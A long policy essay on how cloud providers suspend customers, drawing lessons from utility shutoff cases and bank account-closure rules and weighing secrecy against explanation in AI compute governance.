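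Cloud providers may also have a weaker free speech objection than social networks, because they do not arrange customers' files into a public feed. But a provider that drops a customer over the customer's views, as Cloudflare did with the Daily Stormer, could argue that the decision was expressive. *Moody* does not settle how far the First Amendment protects a company that only stores what other people publish.

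### Goldman's case against compelled process

Goldman opposes laws like these partly because of how lawsuits would affect online services. He and Miers argue that these services have to make decisions quickly, without a hearing or the power to gather evidence from both sides, and often without understanding the context. If users could collect statutory damages, far more of them would sue, including people without lawyers, and lawyers would bring class actions. Goldman and Miers mostly criticize laws that force services to carry content. They predict that such laws would make hosting users' posts too expensive, so fewer people could speak online.

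In *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022), Goldman extends his criticism to laws that require companies to disclose or explain their editorial decisions. He argues that such laws affect the decisions themselves, because a service that has to justify each removal to the authorities may choose what it can most easily defend instead of what it thinks is best for its users. To check whether an explanation is true, officials may also have to investigate how the service made the decision, much as if they were asking a newspaper why it refused to print a letter.

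The appeals court that upheld the Texas law was not persuaded. It noted that the platforms already explained many of their decisions and offered appeals, and held that the cost of doing more mattered only if it discouraged protected speech. This only partly answers Goldman, because a large enough cost could lead a service to moderate less or stop hosting users' posts.

Platforms in the EU file billions of statements of reasons a year and still host users' posts, so a duty to explain evidently doesn't make the business impossible. But most of these statements are automated and contain little about the individual case. Companies may satisfy a broad duty cheaply with standard text that wouldn't help a suspended customer understand the decision.

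Goldman's objections are weaker for cloud hosting. A provider probably suspends far fewer business customers than a social network removes posts, and each suspension can do much more damage, so it can spend longer on each explanation. Officials checking why a provider suspended a server for cryptocurrency mining would also learn little about the provider's editorial views. His warning about damages is more persuasive. If a provider owed $100,000 for every inadequate notice, spammers with hundreds of accounts could have a strong incentive to sue. A law could reduce this risk by compensating only proven losses, as the DSA does, or by leaving enforcement to a regulator.

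### When the law forbids an explanation

US courts can order a provider not to tell a customer that investigators have demanded the customer's data. Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge can do this if notice would probably endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead someone to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. National security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's prior approval, can carry similar restrictions.

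Gag orders usually prohibit a provider from disclosing a demand for data, and do not require it to suspend the customer. Investigators may want the account to keep running, because a suspension could alert the suspect. If the provider suspends the account for its own reasons, such as a phishing page, it can normally tell the customer so, as long as this does not reveal the secret demand. The provider may have to omit some of its reasons, but it does not have to give a false one.

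In the EU, an authority that orders a provider to act against illegal content must normally allow the provider to tell the customer. Under recital 34, this notice can be delayed in line with EU or national law, particularly during legal proceedings. Article 17 does not apply to such orders, because Article 9 has its own rules on telling the customer. The EU's regulation on terrorist content is a useful model for limiting secrecy. It lets an authority forbid a hosting service to tell a user about a removal for up to six weeks, and for another six if the justification remains. The regulation mainly covers services that make content available to the public, which leaves out most cloud infrastructure, but the same approach would work there.

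Sanctions are different because they generally prohibit a provider from serving a customer, but not from explaining why. A provider may need a government licence to restore an account or return data, but it can usually still name the sanctions it is applying and explain why it thinks they cover the customer. Nayara, for example, disputed Microsoft's interpretation of the EU's sanctions, and such an explanation would have given it something specific to answer.

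## What can be learned from banks and utilities?

Utilities and banks were cutting customers off from services they depend on long before cloud providers were. Courts and legislators have given some of those customers rights that most suspended cloud customers lack, including the right to meet with someone who can correct a mistake and the right to complain to an outside ombudsman. But these rights depend heavily on who owns the company, and customers suspected of a crime can lose many of them.

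### Five shutoffs in Memphis

Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house in Memphis, Tennessee, in October 1972. It had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electricity meters. The Crafts thought the second set did not work, but in 1973 the city's utility began sending them two bills a month. When they learned that both sets were running, they hired a contractor to combine them. He did the job badly, and the second bill kept coming until January 1974. During this time, the utility cut them off five times for nonpayment. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, but she could not get a satisfactory explanation or find out whom else to ask.

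The Crafts sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them six to three in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). The Court first found that they had lost something the Constitution protects, because Tennessee law let a utility cut people off only for good cause, such as failing to pay a just bill. If a customer disputed part of a bill in good faith and paid the rest, a utility that cut off service owed damages if it was wrong. AWS's standard terms give cloud customers no such entitlement, since AWS can end the contract without a reason. Even a city-run cloud with the same terms might therefore owe its customers no hearing.

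The utility's final notice told customers to pay by a certain date or lose service. A flyer came with it, but the version for about 40% of customers offered help only to people who had trouble paying. Another version mentioned disputes, but it is unclear whether the Crafts ever received it. The utility had a procedure for disputes, and processed 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973. But its secretary-treasurer admitted that it had never sent customers a description of the procedure, so they had to hear about it by word of mouth.

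The Court held that this notice was inadequate. Notice is meant to let people prepare their objections, which they can't do if they don't know where to take them. A cutoff notice should therefore state where, during what hours and with whom customers can dispute the bill.

The meeting could be simple, as long as the customer could present the complaint before the cutoff to an employee with the authority to review the bill and correct errors. The utility could still cut off service if it concluded that the bill was right. The Crafts also asked for an impartial decision-maker and a written decision, but the Court did not decide whether they were entitled to either.

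The Court reached this result with the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Losing heat or water even briefly can endanger someone's health, and the utility's reliance on computers made errors a real risk. A meeting would put little burden on the utility, which had at least 30 days between the bill and the cutoff to hold one. The utility argued that customers could sue instead, but the Court thought most disputes involved too little money to justify hiring a lawyer.

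Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the majority had trivialised the Constitution. The notice included a phone number, and any of the 30 or 40 employees who answered it could delay a cutoff for three days. About 2,000 customers lost service each month, yet the record contained no case of harm to anyone's health. He also thought the threat of damages protected customers better than "some kind of hearing".

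Stevens's last point is persuasive where a company has to pay for a wrongful cutoff, as in Tennessee, but much less so for cloud providers, whose contracts exclude most of the damages a customer would want to claim. These providers risk little from a lawsuit, so they have less reason to check their decisions carefully, and a hearing becomes more valuable.

### Private utilities and state commissions

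Memphis owned its utility, but four years earlier a customer of a private utility had lost a similar case in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co* (1974). Metropolitan Edison had cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in York, Pennsylvania, on 11 October 1971. She argued that the company was required to give her notice, a hearing and a chance to pay whatever she owed.

Metropolitan Edison held a state certificate to supply electricity to York, and its arrangement with Pennsylvania's utility commission let it cut off nonpayers after reasonable notice (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*). But the Court held that the state's connection with the shutoff was too weak for the Fourteenth Amendment to apply (Jurman 1976, *Constitutional Law*). The state had permitted the company's practice without ordering it. AWS needs no state certificate to rent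 out servers, and no commission approves its terms, so a cloud customer's constitutional claim would be weaker still.

State regulation has given customers of private utilities much of the protection that the Supreme Court denied them in *Jackson*. By the time of the case, New York's rules already let customers dispute a bill with the company and then with the state's Public Service Commission, and the company had to keep the service on in the meantime. Pennsylvania law now requires at least ten days' written notice before most shutoffs, and a doctor's certificate can postpone one.

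The Memphis utility was exempt from Tennessee's commission because the city owned it. The Crafts could therefore invoke the Constitution but had no commission to complain to. A New York customer of a private utility could complain to the commission but probably could not invoke the Constitution, and a US cloud customer can do neither.

In the Craft case, the Supreme Court cited evidence that 16% of the complaints New York's utility commission investigated had led to an adjustment in the customer's favour. Customers normally had to complain to the company first, so the commission was probably finding mistakes that the company's own staff had let stand. The figure doesn't show how often bills were wrong, because it leaves out everyone who paid a wrong bill without complaining, and it doesn't directly measure mistaken shutoffs.

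### Why banks often don't explain

A bank can commit a crime by explaining why it closed an account, a problem that electricity companies rarely face. Banks must report suspicious payments to the authorities. In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 forbids bank staff to reveal that they have made such a report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The offence, known as tipping off, carries up to two years in prison. US law similarly forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it.

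The British offence has exceptions. For example, staff can discuss a report with colleagues and with the bank's supervisor, and in some circumstances with another bank that deals with the same customer. The offence also does not cover every fact about an account, so a bank that closes an account because the customer threatened a cashier can give that reason.

In practice, though, a bank manager may not know what would prejudice an investigation. Saying too much could lead to prosecution, while a letter without reasons used to carry little risk for the bank. This helps explain why banks sent such letters even to customers they had never reported.

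### Britain's 90-day rule

In the UK, HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require banks and other payment companies to give customers who join on or after 28 April 2026 at least 90 days' notice before closing an account with no fixed end date. The notice must explain the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. It must also tell the customer how to complain to the company, and about any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free service set up by Parliament to settle disputes between financial companies and their customers.

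These rights apply only to contracts made on or after that date. Someone who opened an ordinary account in 2015 still gets two months' notice and has no new right to an explanation under the regulations. Many businesses could also miss out because, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), customers other than consumers, charities and the very smallest businesses can agree to give up these protections. A bank could presumably include such a waiver in its standard terms.

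The government left banks to decide whether to close an account. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2025 that closures are "generally commercial decisions" but that banks must treat customers fairly (Hansard, 2025). HM Treasury had concluded that two months was too little time for people and businesses to find another provider, and that customers were unlikely to understand why they had lost an account.

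A bank does not have to give any notice in these cases:

- It cannot complete the checks on the customer that money laundering law requires.
- Immigration law, the financial regulator or a minister requires the closure.
- It has reasonable grounds to suspect a link between the account and a serious crime.
- It reasonably believes that the customer has probably committed an offence while supplying goods or services to others, and has used the account for this.

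Under a milder exception, the bank can skip the 90 days if a customer harasses its staff or obtained the account only by giving false information, but it still has to send the full notice without delay. If any of these duties conflicts with another law, such as the ban on tipping off, the other law prevails, but only to the extent of the conflict.

The exception for serious crime is wide. HM Treasury first proposed that a bank would need a reasonable belief that a crime was involved, but lowered this to reasonable suspicion after the industry objected that belief was too hard to establish. Money laundering counts as a serious crime, so most customers whom a bank has reported will probably get no notice or reasons. Innocent customers under suspicion are treated the same way, though they need an explanation most. Because the new rule makes banks explain most closures, a customer who gets no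 explanation may also have reason to suspect that the bank has reported them.

That customer can still complain to the ombudsman, if eligible. The ombudsman can accept evidence from the bank in confidence and show the customer only a summary, so someone outside the bank can test a suspicion the bank is not allowed to disclose. The ombudsman's decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. New York kept electricity on while a complaint was pending, but the regulations do not keep the account open, so a customer may have to move to another bank before getting an answer.

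The 90 days also apply only when a bank ends the contract, so they are a poor guide to sudden suspensions. An older British rule, in the Payment Services Regulations 2017, is closer to the cloud cases. A bank that suspects fraud can block a card immediately, but it has to tell the customer why beforehand or, if that isn't possible, immediately afterwards. It can stay silent only if an explanation would compromise security or break the law, and it must lift the block once the reasons for it no longer apply.

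HM Treasury expects the new closure rules to cost payment companies a total of £76.1 million over ten years, mainly for learning the rules and updating their systems. It did not put a money value on the benefits to customers.

### The US executive order

Recent debate in the United States has focused far more on why banks drop customers than on the procedure they follow. On 7 August 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", which it describes as refusing or withdrawing financial services because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. The order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for "individualized, objective, and risk-based" decisions and directs regulators to investigate the banks they supervise.

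One part of the order does provide a remedy. It gave lenders in the loan programmes of the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, 120 days to make reasonable efforts to find former clients whom they had debanked in breach of the agency's rules, reinstate them and notify them. The agency passed this instruction on to its lenders that August and required them to report on their compliance, according to ICBA's *OCC releases findings on large bank debanking activities*. Clients did not have to appeal, or even know why they had lost service, but the order creates no right that they can enforce in court.

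Regulators have since changed their own conduct more than the banks'. On 7 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a final rule on reputation risk, the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad. The rule, which took effect on 9 June according to the Federal Register (2026), bars both agencies from criticising a bank for taking this risk or encouraging it to close accounts because of customers' views. It "does not impose requirements or obligations on supervised institutions", as the FDIC notes in *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), so it gives customers no right to notice, reasons or appeal. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue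 Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

In October 2026 the OCC reported on the nine largest banks it supervises, after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents. It found that the banks mostly lacked clear, measurable standards for judging reputation risk (Brown, 2026, *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*). Without such standards, a customer would have trouble showing on appeal that a bank's decision was wrong.

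Brown also describes a case that shows why it matters when a company records its reasons. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused services to a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to the retailer's politics. Anyone reviewing the decisions from those records would have seen an incomplete account. If the bank had been required to send the retailer its reasons at the time, a later change would have been much easier to detect. The bank says its policies prohibit political discrimination and that it has improved its practices.

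The OCC accepted that money laundering rules can justify turning a customer away, but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". A cloud provider could use a vague reference to security in the same way. The OCC has improved how it handles complaints and is considering further changes to its rules for large banks, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026).

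Neither country seems to have good public figures on how many closures banks reverse. The OCC could not measure how common politically motivated refusals were, and complaint counts don't measure how many closures there were or how many were wrong. The small business lenders' compliance reports would be an obvious place to look for a count of reinstated customers.

### Which lessons carry over to the cloud

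| | Utilities | Banks | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast a cutoff hurts the customer | Hours, if it stops heat or water | Days, as wages and bills go unpaid | Minutes to hours |
| Risk of leaving service on during a dispute | Usually just an unpaid bill | Criminals may move money | An attack may keep harming strangers |
| Substitutes | Usually none for a household | Other banks, if they will accept the customer | Other providers, but moving can take months and requires the data |
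| What the company can see | Meter readings and payments | Payments and who is at each end | Processor use and network traffic, sometimes files |
| Outside review | State commissions for most private utilities | An ombudsman in the UK; regulators take complaints in the US | None for most cutoffs |

The Craft case's lessons about notice and authority apply almost unchanged to compute and cloud providers. A provider of any size can tell customers how to dispute a cutoff and put them in touch with an employee who can reverse it. Mary Craft's visits to the utility closely resemble Abdelkader Boudih's exchanges with nine AWS support agents, none of whom could change the decision.

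A meeting before the cutoff suits only some cloud cases. The Court could require one because the utility risked little by waiting, and a cloud provider also risks little when the problem is an unpaid bill. The provider could follow Tennessee's rule and keep the servers on while a customer disputes part of a bill in good faith and pays the rest. Google already does part of this by not treating such disputed amounts as late. A provider can't wait for a meeting before taking down a phishing page, so the British rule on blocked cards is a better model there.

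Memphis also cut customers off in stages. It stopped the electricity first and left the other services on for about five more days. The meter reader could postpone the cutoff if the customer explained that illness had prevented payment. A cloud provider with an unpaid bill could begin by blocking new servers and leave existing ones running, as already happens when a Google reseller suspends a customer. Each stage gives a customer who missed the emails another chance to notice the problem before losing all service.

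Cloud providers arguably need to hear from the customer more than banks do. A bank can see who sent a payment, who received it and how much it was for, whereas a cloud provider may see only that a processor is busy.

For the same reason, copying Britain's exception for serious crime would be a mistake. Like the Santa Clara exception for spam, phishing and malware, it could deny an explanation to many of the customers who need one. The milder exception for false information and harassment would work better because it removes the waiting period but still requires an explanation. Cloud providers also generally lack the banks' excuse for silence, because gag orders apply only to particular investigations.

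An outside reviewer like the ombudsman would be useful where a provider has a real secret to protect. Google could show a reviewer the signal that led it to suspend SSLMate without revealing it to cryptocurrency miners. This would be harder to set up than a better notice. The ombudsman works because the law makes banks take part and obey its decisions, and cloud providers have no similar obligation. A cloud version would also need to cover larger businesses, which the British rules let banks leave out. Railway would probably have been too big to qualify for mandatory protection.

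The 90-day notice period would make sense when a provider ends a contract without accusing the customer of anything. AWS promises only 30 days in that case. HM Treasury decided that two months was too short to replace a bank account, and moving a company's software to another cloud is harder than moving money to another bank.

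## Does secrecy about cutoffs help or harm safety?

Unlike banks, cloud providers can rarely say that the law forbids them to explain a cutoff, but they can argue that a warning or explanation would help a dangerous customer. This argument matters more now that researchers and governments look to cloud providers to help stop dangerous uses of AI.

### Compute providers as enforcers

Training the most advanced AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that this makes the companies that run the chips well placed to help enforce rules on AI, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks watch for money laundering. The paper focuses on the most capable general-purpose models, so the extra checks would affect only a small number of large customers.

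A provider would act as a record keeper, a verifier and an enforcer, as well as protecting models from theft. As a record keeper, it would store who rented which chips and for how long, which providers mostly do already for billing. If an AI system later caused harm, investigators could use these records to trace who built it.

Verification means checking that customers are who they say they are and that they are using the chips as they declared. A provider can do some of this without reading a customer's files. The number of chips, their power use and the traffic between them are all signs of whether the customer is training a large model. The provider can also multiply the chips' speed by the rental time to get an upper limit on how much computing the customer has done.

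As an enforcer, the provider refuses or withdraws compute. It could hold back chips until a developer proves that it has told the government about a large training run, or stop a run that exceeds the developer's approval. It could also take milder steps, such as slowing a suspicious workload while it investigates, stopping only that workload, or fining the customer. But Heim and colleagues note that providers can't yet recognise a particular dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data, whereas they can easily shut down a whole account.

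Heim and colleagues cite software that was 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads of ten designs, but they note that researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than a real data centre's. In real use, they write, "even a 5% error rate may be prohibitively high", because a provider might report an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and following up when the software is unsure.

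The proposal offers much less to a customer who has already lost access. Its list of what a licensing scheme might include has "a process for appeal and corrective action", but doesn't specify who would hear the appeal or how long it could take. The proposal is presented as a conceptual model that needs more work, so some gaps are understandable, but this one would matter a great deal to a developer whose halted training run had cost tens of millions of dollars.

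*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring providers to refuse large amounts of compute to anyone whose identity they have not verified. It cites banking as a model, including the $1.3 billion fine the US imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. Because fines like this punish a company for missing criminals but not for turning away innocent people, they would give cloud providers good reason to suspend customers on weak evidence.

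*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total compute twice a year to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. Providers would probably also have to share information, because a customer could stay under a limit by splitting its work among several of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same problem with customers already refused by one provider.

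If providers shared their suspicions about customers, cutoffs would be harder to evade, but mistakes would do more harm. A business that one provider wrongly suspends can now try another. If the first provider had passed on its suspicions, the business might find that nobody would rent it chips, and it might never learn why.

Monitoring also has limits that secrecy can't fix. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes a lack of systematic tests of whether software can recognise AI training that a customer has disguised. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring customers' activities on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. It also says it is unclear whether someone misusing a finished model, for example to find flaws in software, would use enough compute to stand out.

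### US rules on cloud customers' identity

The United States has been trying for several years to regulate who can rent compute. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identities of foreign customers, which its Bureau of Industry and Security said would make it harder for foreign hackers to use American servers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained very large AI models. This reporting requirement came from an executive order on AI that President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The proposal was still not final in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, and it does not appear to have become final since.

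On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply export controls to people who use American chips remotely (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that its powers do not cover cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a guide to the bill by the think tank IAPS. IAPS estimates that reported cloud access could increase China's compute supply by at least 60% in 2026. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, also wants providers to be required to check customers' identities. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still moving through Congress on 30 July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

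The Bureau then acted without the bill by controlling the chips instead of the cloud service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to firms headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including who owns them. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

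Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined capacity. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than it takes to train a leading model. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

Data centres that already serve such firms have 90 days from the effective date (until mid-February 2027) to get a licence if they want to continue, so the firms have the same period of warning that they could lose service. They could use that time to train as much as possible, a risk the government evidently accepted. Since the rule depends on where a company is based rather than what it has done, there is no misconduct that a warning would help it hide.

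These customers could still need an explanation. If a data centre operator wrongly concluded that a Singaporean company had a Chinese parent, the company could dispute this with its ownership records, but only if it knew that this was the reason for the cutoff.

### What secrecy can protect

Suppose a customer has secretly trained a model to carry out cyberattacks. The model is a file of numbers. If it has a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, the file takes up two terabytes. The customer could copy it in less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. With a 24-hour warning, the customer could take the model, delete the evidence of how it was made and start renting chips elsewhere. The Israeli military unit that lost its Azure storage reportedly had time to move a much larger archive.

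An explanation can also teach a customer how to avoid detection. If a provider says it noticed three weeks of steady power use, the customer will know to vary its power use next time. The customer could also split the work among several accounts or providers, as some bank customers split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a report.

Heim and colleagues think the largest training runs are harder to disguise or split among providers. Disguising a run makes it less efficient, which is expensive when the run already costs tens of millions of dollars. They also argue that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the government set its limit slightly above the compute used for the largest existing models, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below the limit at each one, and few companies have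 that many suitable chips. A developer could therefore know the exact limit and still find it hard to evade. Smaller dangerous projects are much easier to split up, so secrecy about detection probably matters more for them.

Giving notice can also delay a cutoff, and during a cyberattack every minute of delay may harm more victims. A training run is usually less urgent because the model can't do much damage until someone uses it. Developers save their progress regularly, so a provider can pause a run and ask questions without destroying the work. The pause would cost an innocent developer money, but much less than starting again.

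### A million accounts

A provider that gives no reasons may catch more abusers, but it will also leave more innocent customers without service. An invented example shows how large the second effect can be. Imagine a provider with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its software catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, and the provider suspends every account that the software flags:

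- abusive accounts suspended: 1,000 × 95% = 950
- innocent accounts suspended: 999,000 × 0.5% = 4,995

Only 950 of the 5,945 suspensions, or 16%, are right, because innocent accounts so greatly outnumber abusive ones.

Now suppose that everyone can appeal, and that appeals restore 90% of the innocent accounts and 5% of the abusive ones. The provider restores service to about 4,500 innocent customers and about 47 abusers. About 500 innocent accounts and 903 abusive ones remain suspended, so about 64% of the remaining suspensions are correct.

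These results depend on innocent customers being able to show they are innocent. If the provider gives no reasons, many of them won't know what to disprove. If this reduces their success rate from 90% to 30% and nothing else changes, about 3,500 innocent accounts stay suspended, and only 21% of the remaining suspensions are correct.

The comparison is still unfair to secrecy, because it assumes that abusers learn nothing from the reasons. Suppose instead that they learn so much that the software catches only 80% of them. The last row of the table shows the result:

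| | Innocent accounts suspended | Abusive accounts suspended | Share of suspensions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before appeals | 4,995 | 950 | 16% |
| After appeals, with reasons | about 500 | about 903 | 64% |
| After appeals, without reasons | about 3,497 | about 903 | 21% |
| After appeals, with reasons that help abusers | about 500 | 760 | 60% |

Compared with secrecy, giving reasons now lets about 143 more abusers keep their accounts but leaves about 3,000 fewer innocent customers suspended, or about 21 for each additional abuser. On these numbers, secrecy does more good than harm only if an average abuser causes more than 21 times as much harm as a wrongful suspension. That seems unlikely for someone mining cryptocurrency with a stolen card but quite possible for someone using AI to attack hospitals, so the same policy may not suit both.

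The most dangerous uses of AI may also involve far fewer customers. If only 200 customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, an error rate of 0.5% produces one false alarm. The provider can have an expert review that case and can talk to the customer before cutting off access. It also has good reason to do so, since a mistake could halt a very expensive project.

Successful appeals can also help a provider improve its detection software. Reducing the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would make about 66% of suspensions correct before any appeals. A provider that makes appeals hopeless loses much of the information it needs to reduce false alarms.

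### What secrecy can hide

Several of the largest cloud providers compete with some of their customers in AI. Google develops its own models, Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI, and Amazon has close ties to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues worry that a provider and a developer with such ties might work together to hide violations, because both would profit from faster progress. They recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

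The same ties could also lead a provider to treat a rival's training run too harshly. It could slow the run for weeks, citing a pending security investigation. If it gave no details, the rival could not tell whether the provider's own partners were treated the same way. This danger seems hypothetical so far, but it would grow if governments gave providers a formal enforcement role.

Governments could misuse the power too. An official who wants to silence a group could issue an order, but the group might challenge it in court. The official could instead quietly ask the group's cloud provider to find a violation of the provider's terms. If the provider did not have to give reasons, the group might never learn that the government was involved. Heim and colleagues warn that countries competing over AI would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through an oversight scheme. They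 think the resulting distrust could hurt providers in countries with such schemes and make other governments less willing to join.

Unexplained cutoffs can also drive away lawful customers. Railway, for example, decided to keep Google Cloud only as a backup. When a company building advanced AI leaves, the provider's records and checks no longer cover its work. The company might build its own data centre or move to a country with fewer rules, and governments would then know less about its work. Heim and colleagues see such moves as a serious threat to any oversight scheme and call for countries to adopt similar rules. Some developers would leave because of the checks themselves, however clearly a provider explained its decisions, but others may accept the checks and still avoid a provider that could cut them off without explanation.

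### Do explanations reduce repeat violations?

Most of the evidence on explanations comes from social media, especially Reddit, a site where volunteer moderators run thousands of discussion groups. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) covers 32 million Reddit posts. Moderators explained only some removals, and users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from people worked no better than those from automated accounts. A companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), found that users who got an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

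A more recent study by Shan and Qiu covers about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts. Users broke fewer rules after a removal, and they improved more if they had received an explanation or guidelines, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026).

None of these studies assigned explanations at random. Moderators may have given more explanations to users who seemed willing to learn, and those users might have improved anyway. Moderators who write explanations may also run their groups better in other ways. The studies are therefore good evidence that explanations are correlated with better behaviour, but weaker evidence that explanations cause it.

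Enforcement can also work without much explanation. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that Facebook users broke fewer rules after the platform deleted comments of theirs that software had flagged, while hiding flagged comments had little effect. In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that deleting comments in a Reddit debating group reduced immediate rule-breaking, but found no evidence of other lasting improvements. A provider could fairly argue that a suspension may change a customer's behaviour even without a stated reason, but this helps only if the customer can work out what to change.

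The best evidence on serious violations comes from *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), which followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. The study used each user's later posts to estimate the probability that the user had complied, kept breaking the rules or largely stopped posting. The average estimated probability of compliance was 88% after a formatting violation and 77% after harmful or illegal content.

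Reasoned explanations seemed to help when users had broken a clear rule they could easily follow next time, such as how to format a post. For harmful content, long messages were associated with more resistance, and the association was nearly five times as strong as for account problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that moderators can stop serious violators from posting but can't easily persuade them to behave better. They also found that users complied more with automated accounts than with human moderators. These results are observational too, and the differences in resistance were small for most users.

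These findings about removed posts are harder to apply to cloud suspensions. A Reddit user who loses a post can try again immediately, while a suspended cloud customer loses the whole service. This is closer to a ban, which Alsup says often makes people resentful and defiant. But a business has more reason than a Reddit user to obey a rule it understands, because its income depends on its account.

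The findings apply best to customers who broke a rule unintentionally, such as the owner of a hacked website, and poorly to determined abusers, who usually know that what they are doing is forbidden. For example, an explanation from the provider won't stop someone who rents servers with stolen cards.

For such people, the more important question is whether an explanation helps them avoid getting caught. The studies can't show this because they mostly count the violations that moderators notice. If a user's posts stop being removed, the user may have started following the rules or may have learned to hide violations better. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research leaves this unclear. The Reddit results are therefore a good reason to give explanations to ordinary customers, but they don't show that giving detailed ones to criminals is safe.

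They do suggest that providers can explain suspensions at little cost. If automated messages work about as well as human ones, a provider doesn't need a person to write to every suspended customer, but it does need software that records its findings and can include them in the message.

### Silence before a cutoff

Secrecy is easiest to defend before a cutoff, when a warning could let the customer finish an attack or remove a dangerous model. But only some cutoffs carry these risks. A customer with an unpaid bill has little to gain from destroying evidence, and a customer about to become ineligible under a new export rule can read the rule for itself.

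Secrecy of this kind also doesn't need to last long. The provider can copy the relevant logs and disks, then suspend the account and notify the customer at the same time. After that, the customer can no longer delete the evidence and will soon notice that its servers have stopped.

For the largest AI projects, an early warning may even help enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers track each customer's use of chips and set warnings at fractions of a legal limit. If customers also received these warnings, an honest developer could get approval in time to avoid a cutoff, while a dishonest one would learn little because the limit would already be public.

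### Withholding the reasons afterwards

A provider can explain which rule it applied and what the customer did without revealing how it found out. For example, it could say, "Your account trained a model above the legal limit between 3 and 20 June, and we have no record of the required approval." An innocent developer could reply with the approval, or show that it had trained several smaller models instead. The provider would not have to mention power use or network traffic, the details that would most help someone evade detection.

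Telling a customer the facts behind a cutoff would sometimes reveal where they came from. Heim and colleagues expect some enforcement to rest on intelligence from law enforcement agencies, and even a short description might expose an informant. The provider then has a good reason to withhold the facts, at least for a time. But a customer that hasn't seen the evidence can't correct mistakes in it, so someone else has to check it.

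Abusers can open many cheap accounts and compare the explanations they receive to work out where the limits are. This is a serious problem with anonymous accounts, because abusers lose almost nothing when one is closed. It is less serious if the provider has verified the customer's identity, because the customer can't so easily return under another name. Identity checks therefore make it safer to give reasons, and a provider that demands a customer's ownership records has less excuse for refusing to explain a cutoff.

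For most suspensions, withholding all reasons seems to do more harm than good. It makes appeals much less effective, and a provider can protect most of its detection methods by leaving them out of the explanation. In a few very dangerous cases, helping one abuser could do enough harm to justify saying almost nothing.

### Withholding the totals

The case for keeping suspension totals secret is much weaker. Knowing how many accounts a provider suspended last year doesn't teach a customer how to disguise a training run. Abusers might use the figures to find a lenient provider, but regulators could also use them to find that provider and ask why it suspends so few customers.

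If only three companies in a country can train leading models, a report of one suspension might reveal which company it was. To reduce that risk, a provider can publish a range instead of an exact count, or wait a year before reporting, as companies already do with some national security requests.

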